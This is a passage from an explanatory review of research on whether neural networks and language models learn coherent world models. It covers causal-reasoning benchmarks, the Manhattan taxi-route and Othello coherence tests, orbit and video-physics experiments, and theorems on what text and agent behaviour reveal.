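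Some of the human-like mistakes of earlier models have also disappeared. In tests by Zečević and colleagues, GPT-3 answered that a kilogram of metal is heavier than a kilogram of feathers. When the prompt followed this claim with the words "is what most people say, but in reality", GPT-3 answered that they weigh the same. GPT-4 answered all five questions of this kind correctly.

### Failures that remain in 2026

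Current reasoning models rarely fail at short causal questions that supply all the necessary facts, even when the variables are invented. They also do well on some practical tasks. *CausalDS* (2026) tests AI agents on causal problems in data science. In one set of its results, GPT-6 had a pass rate of 96.1%, ahead of Gemini at 78.7%, but in another set GLM 5.3 ranked first and GPT-6 Astra fourth.

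The most striking exception is CounterBench, a set of formal counterfactual questions with abstract variable names. According to *Better Think Thrice* (2026), the benchmark's creators found that language models performed near chance, and Clarke and colleagues found the same with newer models. On 1,200 questions, where chance is 50%, GPT-3.5 scored 48.6% and GPT-5.6 Sol with reasoning scored 52.1%. The random forest trained on CLadder's surface features scored 79.1%.

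Clarke and colleagues take this as evidence that high scores on CLadder do not generalise. They may be right, but GPT-5.6 Sol answers 93% of CLadder's deterministic counterfactuals correctly, and it would be surprising if three years of progress had made no difference to a similar task. The random forest's score suggests that CounterBench's answers depend partly on surface wording. Models may also interpret the questions differently from the people who wrote the answer key, which someone could check by working through a sample by hand.

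In *The Illusion of What If*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) tested language models on longer, open-ended counterfactuals, using 220 what-if questions they had collected on science, the humanities and combinations of the two. They converted each model's written answer into a graph of events and mechanisms, then checked whether the causal steps held together. The answers read fluently but often skipped causal steps or drifted from the changed premise.

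Models may also give a definite answer when the facts do not determine one. *CausalT5k* therefore allows "conditional" as an answer to its counterfactual questions, alongside "valid" and "invalid". For example, whether the road would have been wet without the rain depends on whether the town has a hose or a faulty sprinkler.

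## Tests of coherence, 2024 to 2026

Tests of causal reasoning usually score each answer separately, so a language model can do well on them even if its answers are inconsistent with one another. Since 2024, researchers have tested for coherence directly, mainly in small worlds whose true states they know, such as street maps, board games and planetary orbits. Several networks that predicted almost perfectly turned out to be incoherent.

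### Why legal moves are not enough

Suppose a town has one street with four junctions, A, B, C and D, from west to east. A route is a starting junction followed by a list of moves, E for east and W for west. A driver can go east or west from both B and C, so a network that confuses the two junctions will not make an illegal move straight away. The error can appear only on a later move, because a driver can go east twice from B but only once from C.

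*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) presents a test of whether a network has recovered a world. The test applies to any world that works as a deterministic finite automaton, which has a finite number of states and a rule that gives the next state after each move. A network has recovered such a world if, after every history, it allows exactly the continuations that the true state allows. The network counts as allowing a continuation if it gives each step a probability above a small threshold, such as 1%. A network can get the set of legal next moves right nearly every time and still be far from recovering the world, although getting it exactly right every time would guarantee recovery.

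The test compares two histories at a time. Let W₁ and W₂ be the continuations that are legal from the two true states, and M₁ and M₂ the ones that the network allows after the two histories. The true boundary, T, contains the continuations that are legal from the first state but become illegal from the second at their last move. For B and C, with continuations of up to two moves, T contains only EE. The network's boundary, N, is the same thing computed from M₁ and M₂. Two fractions then measure the errors:

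recall = |T ∩ (M₁ \ M₂)| / |T|  precision = |N ∩ (W₁ \ W₂)| / |N|

*Sequence distinction* compares pairs of histories that lead to different states. Recall is the share of true differences that the network reproduces, and precision is the share of the network's differences that are true. *Sequence compression* compares pairs of histories that lead to the same state, so N should be empty. A pair scores 1 if N is empty and 0 otherwise. Three simple programs for the town show why both measures are needed.

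| Program | Illegal moves | Compression: B reached from A, and B reached from D | Distinction recall: B reached from A, and C reached from A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has the correct map | None | 1 | 1 |
| Allows both moves everywhere | At A and D | 1 | 0 |
| Never turns round | None | 0 | 1 |

At junction B, the program that never turns round allows only E if it came from A and only W if it came from D. All its moves are legal, but it treats B as two different places.

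Vafa and colleagues use a variant of Connect-4 to show that a program can make legal moves in most positions without keeping track of the board. Players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full, and the only illegal move is to choose a full column. A program that picks columns at random therefore makes only legal moves until a column fills up. If each column has room for 1,000 discs, no column is full in (1000/1001)⁷, or 99.3%, of all possible combinations of column heights. The program's distinction recall is still 0 for every pair of boards, because it allows the same continuations from every board.

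### Taxi routes in New York

The main experiment used a map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Vafa and colleagues used records of taxi rides to generate three kinds of turn-by-turn directions: shortest paths, "noisy" shortest paths with street lengths randomly altered to imitate traffic, and random walks. They trained transformers with either 89 million or 1.5 billion parameters on each kind to predict the next direction.

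The networks scored much lower on coherence than on the usual tests, where they did extremely well. Nearly every turn they predicted was legal. They produced valid routes between new origins and destinations 96% to 99% of the time, and the network trained on shortest paths found the true shortest path 97% of the time. A linear probe could also recover the current intersection from the activations.

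| Training routes | Probe accuracy | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 91% | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Noisy shortest paths | 92% | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 99% | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The random-walk network was readable without being consistently coherent. A probe almost always found the right intersection, but about half the time the network allowed different continuations after two routes to the same place.

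To see what map the directions implied, the researchers collected the random-walk network's routes for 6,400 pairs of origins and destinations, and a program drew streets to fit them. The program kept the real intersections and added a false street only when a route could not be drawn without one. The resulting map had streets labelled north-west that ran east, and others that could exist only as flyovers. When the researchers instead added errors to correct routes at the network's error rate, the reconstructed map was much closer to the real one, so occasional errors do not explain the network's map.

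The incoherence also caused problems in practice. In another test, a program sometimes replaced the network's chosen turn with a random legal one from which the destination could still be reached. The table gives the percentage of valid routes.

| Training routes | No detours | 1% chance per turn | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 99 | 69 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Noisy shortest paths | 96 | 52 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
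| Random walks | 99 | 99 | 100 | 97 | 74 |

The shortest paths in the training data averaged about 38 turns, so a 1% chance of a detour at each turn would affect roughly a third of such routes. About a third of the routes failed, which suggests that one detour was usually enough to make a route fail.

Random walks probably helped because they include turns that nobody would choose on the way to a destination, so the network learned how to continue after them. The random-walk network also had about 40 times as much training data as the shortest-path network, but variety seems to matter more than quantity. The network trained on noisy shortest paths had 14 times as much data as the shortest-path network and was no more coherent.

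The measures are somewhat unfair to networks trained on shortest paths. Such a network should give almost no probability to a legal turn in the wrong direction, but the distinction measure can count this as an error. This doesn't explain the failures after detours or the random-walk network's compression score. The 1% threshold is another weak point. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) calls such thresholds sensitive and proposes a threshold-free test that uses adversarial sequences, which are chosen to provoke errors.

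Random data also helped in Othello. The version of Othello-GPT trained on random games did well on both measures, while the version trained on tournament games did badly and failed as soon as detours began.

Vafa and colleagues also tested eight language models on puzzles about three people in three seats. "Ann is in seat 1 and Bob is in seat 2" and "Bob is in seat 2 and Cal is in seat 3" imply the same arrangement, so a model should accept the same further statements after either. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that specified the full arrangement, but its compression score was 0.21 and distinction recall 0.56. The best compression score was 0.53, from Qwen 1.5 with 110 billion parameters.

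### Accurate orbits without Newton's law

The automaton tests look only at continuations in the world a network trained on, but a good world model should also help with new tasks. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, therefore tested how networks generalise from a small amount of new data, which depends on their inductive biases. For the town with one street, their "inductive bias probe" would work as follows:

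1. Give each junction a random label, 0 or 1.
2. Fine-tune a copy of the network on a few routes, each paired with the label of its last junction.
3. Record the copy's predictions for other routes.
4. Repeat with new labels, 100 times in all.

The network should always make the same prediction for two routes to B, but often different predictions for a route to B and a route to C. One score measures how consistently the network makes the same predictions for the same state, and another measures how well its predictions distinguish different states. On both scores, 0 is uninformative and 1 is perfect.

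One of the test worlds was a line of up to five positions, almost identical to the town but with an extra move for staying put. With five positions, every network made only legal moves. The transformer scored 0.48 for respecting states and 0.68 for distinguishing them. An LSTM, an older kind of network that updates a running memory after each move, scored 0.78 and 0.92.

In Othello, the transformer scored 0.70 and 0.62 on the probe's two measures. An untrained transformer scored 0.71 and 0.84, so by these measures learning the game had not helped. The trained network was especially likely to confuse different boards with the same legal moves, as one would expect if it tracked only as much of the board as it needed for the next move. But learning the game helped a lot with some new tasks. After fine-tuning to predict which player had more discs, the trained network was 95.6% accurate and the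 untrained one 75.4%, so the probe scores understate what the trained network had learned.

The best-known experiment in the paper concerns planetary orbits. Johannes Kepler's ellipses predict where a planet will be, but Isaac Newton's law of gravitation also gives the force on it:

F = G m₁m₂ / r²

Here m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun, r is the distance between them, and G is a constant. Vafa and colleagues trained a 109-million-parameter transformer to predict planets' next positions, using 10 million simulated solar systems. Its predictions on new systems had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect.

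They then fine-tuned the network to predict forces. When fine-tuned on 1% of the true forces in our solar system, it predicted the rest badly. In a larger test, they fine-tuned it on about 9,000 simulated systems and used symbolic regression, a search for a formula that fits, to find out what law its predictions followed. The search produced a different wrong formula for each of five samples of systems. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which ignores distance. The data did not cause these errors, because a simple nearest-neighbour program given the true masses, positions and velocities led to the correct law in all five samples.

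Vafa and colleagues also ran a small test on the large language models o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They gave each model 450 positions of a planet orbiting a sun, with the force at ten of them, and asked it to predict the force at the other 440. They did not tell the models that the numbers were forces. Across five solar systems, most of the predictions were poor, and symbolic regression did not recover Newton's law for any of the models.

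The task was solvable. In the sample prompt, one known point has the planet at (−26.06, −7.01) and the number 0.00002908. Multiplying this number by the squared distance from the sun, 728.3, gives about 0.0212, as does the same calculation for the next known point. A solver who noticed this could have found every missing value by division. The three models had certainly seen Newton's law in training, so they probably failed to recognise that it applied, which is still a failure of transfer. But five solar systems and one prompt are too little evidence for a general conclusion about language models.

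### Design choices that lead to Newton's law

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the orbit network's failure to the way it received positions. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own token. Neighbouring bins started with unrelated random representations, and the network never fully learned which were close together. The best linear readout of position from these representations had an R² of only 0.86. The network needs accurate positions to compute the planet's distance from the sun, and it needs that distance to compute the force.

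In a simpler experiment with waves, Liu and colleagues measured how the error depends on the number of training tokens, D, and the number of bins, V:

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 × D^(−1.15) × V^(1.33)

By this formula, doubling the number of bins requires about 2.2 times as much data for an equally good map. They made three changes to the design:

- *Continuous coordinates.* The network receives positions as numbers, so it does not have to learn which ones are close together.
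- *Noisy training.* Small errors in continuous predictions build up and can send the planet into the sun or off to infinity. Adding random noise to the past positions during training teaches the network to correct them.
- *A short memory.* The network sees only the last two positions instead of up to 100.

The third change is the one that brings out the force. Over a short time step Δt, Newton's laws give the next position approximately as

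r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) − GM r(t) Δt² / |r(t)|³

where r is now the planet's position relative to the sun, and M is the sun's mass. The first two terms continue the motion in a straight line and the third is the pull of the sun. A network with only two positions has to work out this pull, or something equivalent, to predict well. With 100 positions, it can fit an ellipse to the past and extend the curve. Linear probes found what this would lead one to expect.

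| Positions available | R² for the force | R² for the shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

The network with the longer memory also predicted orbits better, because fitting a curve to many points is less sensitive to noise. So the ellipse network is a good model of orbits, but it doesn't help much with questions about force. Selecting networks for accurate prediction would therefore have favoured Kepler's description over Newton's.

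The result counters the claim that transformers cannot represent Newton's law, but it does not address much of the earlier criticism. Every simulated system had a sun of the same mass, and the evidence comes from probes rather than new tasks. The researchers also had to know that two positions are enough, which is a fact about Newtonian mechanics. In *From Observation to Insight*, Posner, Lei and Schölkopf (2026) argue more generally that accurate prediction is not scientific discovery, and propose designing systems around reusable mechanisms. Their proposal is close to the modular, causal world model that Bengio and Hu wanted.

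### Video models and physical laws

Video generators train on videos of moving objects, so they might seem more likely than language models to learn physics. Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024) tested whether they do in *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, using simple simulated videos of balls that rolled at a constant speed, collided or fell. They trained models from scratch on up to 3 million videos, then had them continue each test video from its first three frames.

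For rolling balls, the largest model's average error in speed was 0.012 when speeds and sizes were within the range of the training videos. This was close to the measurement error of 0.010. Outside that range the error was 0.427, and neither more data nor a larger model reduced it. More data did help with new combinations of familiar objects, reducing the share of physically implausible videos from 67% to 10%.

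The models often seemed to copy the most similar training video. After training on fast balls moving in both directions, a model could make a slow ball reverse direction for no reason. After training on red balls and blue squares, it could turn a red square into a ball. When training examples matched the new case in different ways, colour had the most influence on which examples the model followed, then size, speed and shape.

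Later tests of video generators also found many errors. In examples from *Principia* (2026), a third ball appeared during a fall, and springs pushed a light block and a heavy one equally far. One generator correctly made a solid cylinder roll faster than a hollow one. *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models* (2026) points out a problem with tests that use written prompts. If the prompt mentions a falling apple, the apple may fall in the video only because the prompt described it falling.

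In *Physical Laws without Physics Loss?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) report a more positive result. They fine-tuned six large video models on 5,206 simulated videos of lamps hanging from a ceiling during an earthquake. Before the fine-tuning, none of the models could produce a normal swing. The training rewarded only accurate video and included no equations.

A real pendulum swings more slowly when it swings wider. Its period is

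T(θ₀) = Tₙ (1 + θ₀²/16 + …)

where θ₀ is the largest angle in radians and Tₙ is the period of a very small swing. The period is 7.1% longer at 60° than at 10°. This effect contributed less than 1% of the motion in the training videos, measured by squared displacement. But when Li and colleagues released the lamp from different angles with the ceiling still, five of the six models reproduced it.

However, the five models needed two seconds of earlier motion as input. Given only a single frame of a lamp held at 60°, just one model made it swing correctly, and only in three of four runs. Another left the lamp hanging in mid-air, although it had reproduced the pendulum's behaviour when given the earlier motion. A video model can therefore learn a law but fail to apply it because it misjudges the current state. The pessimistic results of Kang and colleagues may also be partly due to their use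 of small models trained from scratch. Still, the five models were fine-tuned on thousands of swinging lamps, so their results don't show what they had already learned from ordinary video.

### Marcus, Mitchell and the question of frontier models

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of language models, argues that they lack explicit world models that can be inspected and updated, and that many of their errors follow from this. He points out that models can recite the rules of chess but still make illegal moves. Karvonen's small chess network almost never made an illegal move, however, so next-token training does not inevitably produce such errors. The taxi study supports Marcus's general concern, but it also shows that legal moves are a poor test of a world model, since a network that makes only legal moves may still lack a coherent model of the board.

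Melanie Mitchell takes seriously the possibility that networks rely largely on huge collections of heuristics. She has suggested that people form compact, abstract models partly because their memory and processing are limited. The orbit experiments fit her suggestion well, since the force appeared clearly only when Liu and colleagues restricted the network's memory. Her suggestion might also imply that larger models would be less coherent, because they have more room for heuristics.

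Most of the networks in these experiments were small and trained on one kind of sequence, so the results may be weak evidence about frontier language models. The seating and force tests included large language models, but none newer than 2025. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) tested newer models, including two versions of GPT-5.6, for a different kind of coherence. They asked whether a single degree of belief could explain a model's answers to many differently worded questions about the same event.

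The events were whether a patient had chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the game Werewolf was secretly the werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment would produce the higher average result. For each of 500 cases in each area, a model answered 16 questions. Three asked how likely the event was, and 13 asked for a yes-or-no decision. Smolin and Wilder assumed that each case has one hidden belief z between 0 and 1, and that the probability of a "yes" to question j rises with it:

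ln(pⱼ / (1 − pⱼ)) = αⱼ + βⱼ ln(z / (1 − z)), with βⱼ > 0

They estimated z from some of the answers and used it to predict the others. Many of the decisions posed the same problem in three ways. A model might be told to act if the event was at least 33.3% likely, asked whether to act when missing the event was twice as bad as a false alarm, or offered a bet that won two points if the event happened and lost one if it didn't. All three break even at a probability of one third, so a model that thinks the event is 25% likely should say no each time.

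For the most capable models, the predictions ranked answers correctly about 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They also remained accurate for ways of posing the problem, and for areas, that Smolin and Wilder had left out when fitting the formula. Weaker models were less predictable and often changed their decisions when the wording changed, for example by accepting a bet only at a higher probability. These framing effects largely disappeared in the strongest model. For the best models, a directly stated probability had more than 90% of the predictive value of all the other answers combined.

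This is good evidence that capable models do not simply react to the wording of each question, and it does not support the expectation that larger models will be less coherent. But a consistent belief can still be wrong, and the study covers only one event at a time. In the wet-road example, the test would not detect the mismatch if a model consistently gave rain a 20% chance on an ordinary day and 40% on a wet one, although the correct figure for a wet day is 69%.

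A model's beliefs also vary between conversations. Smolin and Wilder had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 write several separate chains of reasoning about the same case, then asked for a probability several times after each chain. About half of the variation in the answers came from differences between the chains. An answer therefore usually predicted other answers after the same chain better than it predicted answers after a different one.

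## Theorems on what text and behaviour reveal, 2020 to 2026

Experiments on taxi routes and orbits show what particular networks have learned. Since 2020, researchers have tried to prove what any system can learn from text, and what an agent must have learned if it acts well enough. The proofs apply to systems of any size or design, but they assume conditions that real language models meet only partly, if at all.

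### The octopus argument

In *Climbing towards NLU*, Bender and Koller (2020) argued that a system trained only to predict text cannot learn what the text means. They define meaning as a relation M ⊆ E × I, a set of pairs (e, i), where e is an expression and i is something a speaker can use e to communicate. Understanding e means recovering i, which usually concerns something outside language, such as a window that someone wants opened. Text contains only the expressions, so they conclude that a system cannot learn the relation from text alone.

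In Bender and Koller's thought experiment, two English speakers, A and B, live on separate islands and send each other messages over a telegraph cable. An octopus that is very good at statistics, but has never seen the islands, taps the cable and learns to predict B's replies. It then cuts the cable and answers in B's place. It can keep up small talk, but when A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult, it can only repeat something B often said, like "Cool idea, great job!" When A asks how to fend off a bear with some sticks, it can't give a useful answer.

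Bender and Koller put the bear question to GPT-2, which generated the reply "You're not going to get away with this!" Current language models can answer it sensibly, but they were trained on far more text about bears than two islanders would ever write. Bender and Koller hold that the amount of text makes no difference, because people always have new things to say and the octopus would have to memorise infinitely many replies. They assume that memorising is the only alternative to understanding. A network that had learned how bears, sticks and people affect one another would not need to memorise every reply.

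A learner could also get the structure of a world right without knowing what the words refer to. The town with one street and four junctions could have a mirror image where people also swap the words "east" and "west". Both towns would produce the same written routes, so a network trained on those routes could have a perfectly coherent map but no way to tell which end of the street faces the sunrise. The octopus argument is therefore stronger as an argument about reference than about world models.

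Philosophers have questioned the conclusion too. In their section of *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), Potts, Icard and colleagues found no definitive reason to think such models could never understand language, and said scepticism about future models may be premature. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) relates the argument to an older distinction between linguistic meaning, which stays the same across contexts, and speaker meaning, which is what someone intends on a particular occasion. Bender and Koller think text alone teaches neither, but speaker meaning looks harder to learn because it depends on the situation.

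Bender and Koller's example from programming is easier to test. They imagine a model that trains on all the Java code on GitHub and then has to run a program, although the code never shows what running a program does. Colleagues pointed out that the code includes unit tests, which list inputs with their expected outputs. Bender and Koller conceded that a learner could get some meaning from these, but only if its developer had equipped it to recognise and interpret them. Jin and Rinard's later experiment with robot programs counts against that condition. Their network, trained only to predict the next token, learned something about what the commands do from before-and-after grids. But its examples all had the same layout, which made the inputs and outputs much easier to recognise than tests scattered across GitHub.

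The original argument also applies only to systems trained purely to predict text. Developers now also train frontier models on images, human ratings and the results of running code.

### Limits on recovering meaning from form

Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021), in *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, asked whether a learner can work out which expressions are equivalent. The learner can use assertions, pieces of text that give indirect clues about meaning, such as a line of code stating that two expressions are equal. A single correct assertion would show whether two expressions are equivalent if every expression had one fixed value, but values can depend on context. For example, x + 1 equals 2 only where x is 1. Merrill and colleagues proved that for some languages whose expressions depend on context, no program can always recover equivalence, even with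 unlimited text. Two expressions may agree in the first million contexts and differ in the next, so a learner that checks contexts one by one can never be sure they are equivalent. The theorem concerns the worst case and does not show how often a learner would go wrong on ordinary language.

Cheng and Cotterell (2026), in *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language from Textual Corpora*, used information theory to study speaker meaning instead. In their model, a speaker intends a meaning M and produces an utterance U in a context C. The context is everything else that the speaker and listener share, including the earlier conversation. A network turns U into activations, and a decoder guesses M from them. If there are k possible meanings, the probability p of a correct guess satisfies

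p ≤ 1 − (H(M | U) − H₂(p)) / log₂(k − 1)

H(M | U) is the average uncertainty about the meaning, in bits, for someone who has only the utterance. H₂(p) is the uncertainty about whether the guess is right. The first quantity has two parts:

H(M | U) = H(M | U, C) + I(M; C | U)

H(M | U, C) is the uncertainty that remains when the listener knows the context, and I(M; C | U) is the uncertainty that the context removes.

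Suppose a message reads "Meet at the usual place" and there are four equally likely places. The friends know which one, but an outsider has 2 bits of uncertainty, all of it due to missing context. The formula then limits p to 0.25, the same as guessing.

Activations computed from an utterance cannot contain more information about its meaning than the utterance does. The proof combines this fact with Fano's inequality. Once the decoder has guessed, specifying whether the guess is right takes at most H₂(p) bits, and if it is wrong, specifying the true meaning takes at most log₂(k − 1) more. So H(M | U) ≤ H₂(p) + (1 − p) log₂(k − 1), which gives the limit on p.

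The limit holds for a perfect learner with unlimited training text, but it also holds for a person who sees only the message. It comes from information the interpreter lacks, not from how they learned the language. A language model that receives the whole conversation has part of C in its input. The theorem therefore shows much less about learning from a corpus than its title suggests.

Cheng and Cotterell tested the limit on Chinese television subtitles, about a fifth of which leave out a pronoun that viewers can infer. They trained decoders to name the pronoun from the activations of six models with 2 to 14 billion parameters. The calculated ceiling was about 93%. Simply using the pronoun if it was present and "I" otherwise scored 85%, and the decoders did little better. However, the ceiling calculation seems to distinguish subtitles only by which of 12 pronouns they contain, if any. The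 other words may also hold clues, in which case the true ceiling is higher.

Their extension to continuous meanings, such as colours, has a gap in its proof. The proof places reference points at least 2ε apart and assumes that any guess within ε of the true meaning has the same nearest reference point as the true meaning. This can fail near the midpoint between two reference points. For example, on a scale from 0 to 2 with reference points at 0, 1 and 2 and ε = 0.5, the meaning might be 0.49 or 0.51 with equal probability. If the utterance carries no information about which it is, a guess of 0.5 is always within ε of the true meaning, but the stated theorem would cap the success rate at about 77%. The version for a finite set of meanings does not have this problem.

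### The causal hierarchy theorem and reports of experiments

Even a learner that observed the world directly could not always tell cause from effect. The rain table fits both a world where rain wets roads and one where wet roads cause rain. Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues generalised this in 2022 as the causal hierarchy theorem. As Richens and Everitt (2024) explain in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, the theorem implies that the answers to all observational questions are almost always insufficient to answer all interventional ones. "Almost always" means that if the numbers in a causal model were chosen at random, the probability of getting an exception would be zero.

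The idea behind the theorem is that for nearly every causal model, there is another that fits the same observations but gives a different answer for at least one intervention. In the road example, the probability of rain after hosing the road is 0.2 in one model and 0.69 in the other. Observations combined with assumptions can still settle some causal questions, as in Corr2Cause.

The theorem does not apply directly to language models because, as Lampinen and colleagues pointed out, their training text includes reports of experiments as well as passive observations. For example, a town might report that it hosed its road every morning for 30 days and had rain on six of them. This fits the first model well, whereas the second would predict rain on about 21 days, so reading the report is enough to tell the models apart.

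Written reports of interventions cover only those that somebody has tried and described. It can also be hard to tell whether a report describes an intervention. "People who took the vitamin lived longer" could describe either a randomised trial or a survey of people who chose to take it. To predict the effects of untested interventions, a model still needs causal assumptions that link them to the tested ones.

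### Recovering a causal model from decisions

Richens and Everitt also proved a result in the other direction, about what an agent must know if it keeps making good decisions after interventions. Their main assumptions are:

- The agent makes a decision that does not affect its environment, and its payoff depends on both the decision and the environment.
- No single way of deciding is best in every version of the environment.
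- The agent decides optimally after every "local" intervention, such as forcing a variable to a value, and after every random mixture of local interventions. It knows which intervention or mixture applies.

For almost all such tasks, the agent's decisions then determine the causal graph and the probabilities of all the variables that influence the payoff. The proof finds the mixtures at which the agent changes its decision. Suppose an agent bets on whether the road is wet, without looking, and wins 1 if it is right and 0 otherwise. It should bet "wet" when the probability is above 0.5. Three tests recover the rain model:

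1. Force rain, and with probability q also force the road dry. The probability of a wet road is 0.9(1 − q), so the agent changes its bet at q = 4/9. An experimenter can work backwards from this to P(wet | do(rain)) = 0.5/(1 − 4/9) = 0.9.
2. Prevent rain, and with probability q hose the road. The agent again changes its bet at 4/9, which gives P(wet | do(no rain)) = 0.1.
3. Leave the weather alone, and with probability q hose the road. The agent changes its bet at q = 0.324, which gives P(wet) = 0.26 and hence P(rain) = 0.2.

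If wet roads caused rain instead, forcing rain would not affect the bets, so the tests also reveal the direction of causation.

An imperfect agent's regret is the average payoff it loses compared with an optimal agent. When regret is small, the error in the recovered probabilities grows in proportion to it. With a regret of up to 0.02, the first test could give anything from 0.88 to 0.92. Some weak causal links may also be missing from the recovered graph. Richens and Everitt also proved the converse, that an approximately correct causal model is enough to make decisions with low regret.

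### Transition probabilities from choices between goals

In *General agents contain world models* (2025), Richens, Abel and colleagues turned to agents whose actions change the environment. The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent can see the current one. Every state is reachable from every other, and the probability P that action a leads from state s to state s′ stays the same over time. Each goal the agent receives is a sequence of up to n sub-goals, or a choice between such sequences, where n is the goal depth. For every such goal, the agent's probability of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the highest possible, where δ is the maximum failure rate, a form of regret.

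A robot in front of a door that opens on 70% of pushes illustrates how the agent's choices reveal P. Its goal is to push the door ten times, returning to it after each attempt, and to get either at most r openings or more than r. The robot could show which result it has chosen by first pressing one of two buttons.

With r = 6, "more than six" has a probability of 0.65 and "at most six" has 0.35. With r = 7, "at most seven" has a probability of 0.62. An optimal robot therefore chooses "more than six" at r = 6 and "at most seven" at r = 7. This shows that the median number of openings is seven, so P must lie between about 0.64 and 0.74. More pushes narrow the range. An imperfect robot may switch at the wrong r. With δ = 0.5, it could choose "at most six", because 0.35 is more than half of 0.65.

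Richens and colleagues proved that the agent's choices determine an estimate P̂ of each transition probability with

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The table gives this bound for P = 0.9.

| Goal depth n | δ = 0.1 | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.14 | 0.19 | 0.42 |
| 101 | 0.045 | 0.060 | 0.13 |
| 10,001 | 0.0045 | 0.0060 | 0.013 |

For any fixed δ below 1, the bound shrinks towards zero as the goals get deeper, so even an agent that often fails must have learned an accurate model if it is competent at deep enough goals. When δ is small and n is large, the error scales as O(δ/√n) + O(1/n).

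For rare events, the bound can exceed the probability being estimated. If P = 0.001, n = 101 and δ = 0.1, the bound is 0.0047, nearly five times P. An agent can therefore meet the conditions without knowing much about unlikely accidents.

The bound is uninformative at n = 1. Richens and colleagues also proved that nobody can recover the transition probabilities from an agent that is optimal only for goals it must reach on its next step. Such an agent needs to know which action is most likely to work, but not how likely it is to work.

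They tested a simplified version of the procedure in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely on some goals, which violates the theorem's assumptions, but the average error of the recovered model was still low. It fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n as the agents learned to handle goals of greater depth n.

### Why the theorems do not settle the case for language models

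Nobody has shown that a language model meets the conditions of either theorem. The 2024 theorem requires an agent to make good decisions after interventions on every relevant variable. The 2025 theorem requires an agent to be competent at goals that are close to bets on how often an action will succeed, and an agent that bets well on frequencies must almost by definition know them. A useful agent might write software or book flights well without being good at such bets.

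For the taxi networks, finding a route to one destination was a goal of depth 1, and the theorem gives no useful bound at that depth. Their success on ordinary routes was therefore compatible with an incoherent map.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the 2025 result to partly hidden and stochastic settings, which are closer to the real world. It still assumes a capable agent but requires less of it, because the agent's goals need to combine only two different sub-goals.

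Even if a language model met the conditions, its world model might not be readable from its activations. The theorems show that someone could work out the transition probabilities by asking the agent enough questions. Even in the small test environment, trying 50 thresholds for each of the 2,000 combinations of state, action and next state would take 100,000 questions. The probabilities could also be worked out from an enormous table listing the right action for every goal, just as a stored list of moves can predict every tic-tac-toe board. Richens and colleagues stress that their theorem does not show that an agent uses its world model to plan.

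The 2025 theorem does not require an agent to have full causal knowledge. An agent can predict tomorrow's combination of rain and wet road after each of its actions without knowing which causes the other within the same day. Both theorems support Bengio and Hu's view that general competence requires knowledge of how the world works, but they do not settle whether a system should store that knowledge separately.

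### The Platonic representation hypothesis

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) conjectured in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that as networks become more capable, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even if one network learns from text and another from images. Their evidence includes the finding that larger vision and language models are more alike in which items they represent as similar.

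This convergence bears on another of Bender and Koller's thought experiments, in which a system trains on English text and a separate set of unlabelled photos. They argue that nothing would connect the word "dog" to the right photos. But if text and images lead to similar enough arrangements, a learner might match the two without labels, as someone could align two unlabelled maps of the same coast. Convergence makes this more plausible but does not demonstrate it, because researchers need to know which caption belongs to which picture to measure the agreement.

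Gröger and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, tested whether the trend was partly an artefact of measurement. Similarity scores can rise with network size by chance, especially when researchers report the best-matching pair of layers. Two networks with 12 layers each have 144 possible pairs, while two with 48 layers each have 2,304. They estimated the effect of chance by shuffling which items corresponded, then corrected the scores for it.

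*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) reports that the increase in similarity between networks with size largely disappeared for measures that compare the whole arrangement of items, but remained for measures that compare each item's nearest neighbours. If the nearest neighbours of "wet road" are rain, puddle, drain and umbrella in one network and rain, puddle, drain and tyre in another, the networks share three of the four. Larger networks shared more neighbours, but the distances between items did not show the same increase in similarity.

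The correction is disputed. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) show that applying it to the maximum score over layers can remove the trend in the whole-arrangement measures, so they consider global convergence an open question. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming, but finds no consensus on what the networks are converging towards. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) examines the same question for models that predict the effects of actions.

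*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that some of the measured alignment may reflect spurious correlations, and calls for tests based on how networks use their representations. Even real agreement between networks is weak evidence that they are accurate. Writers and photographers both pay more attention to floods than to dry roads, so a text network and an image network could agree closely and both overestimate how often roads flood.

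## Language models and explicit simulators compared, 2023 to 2026

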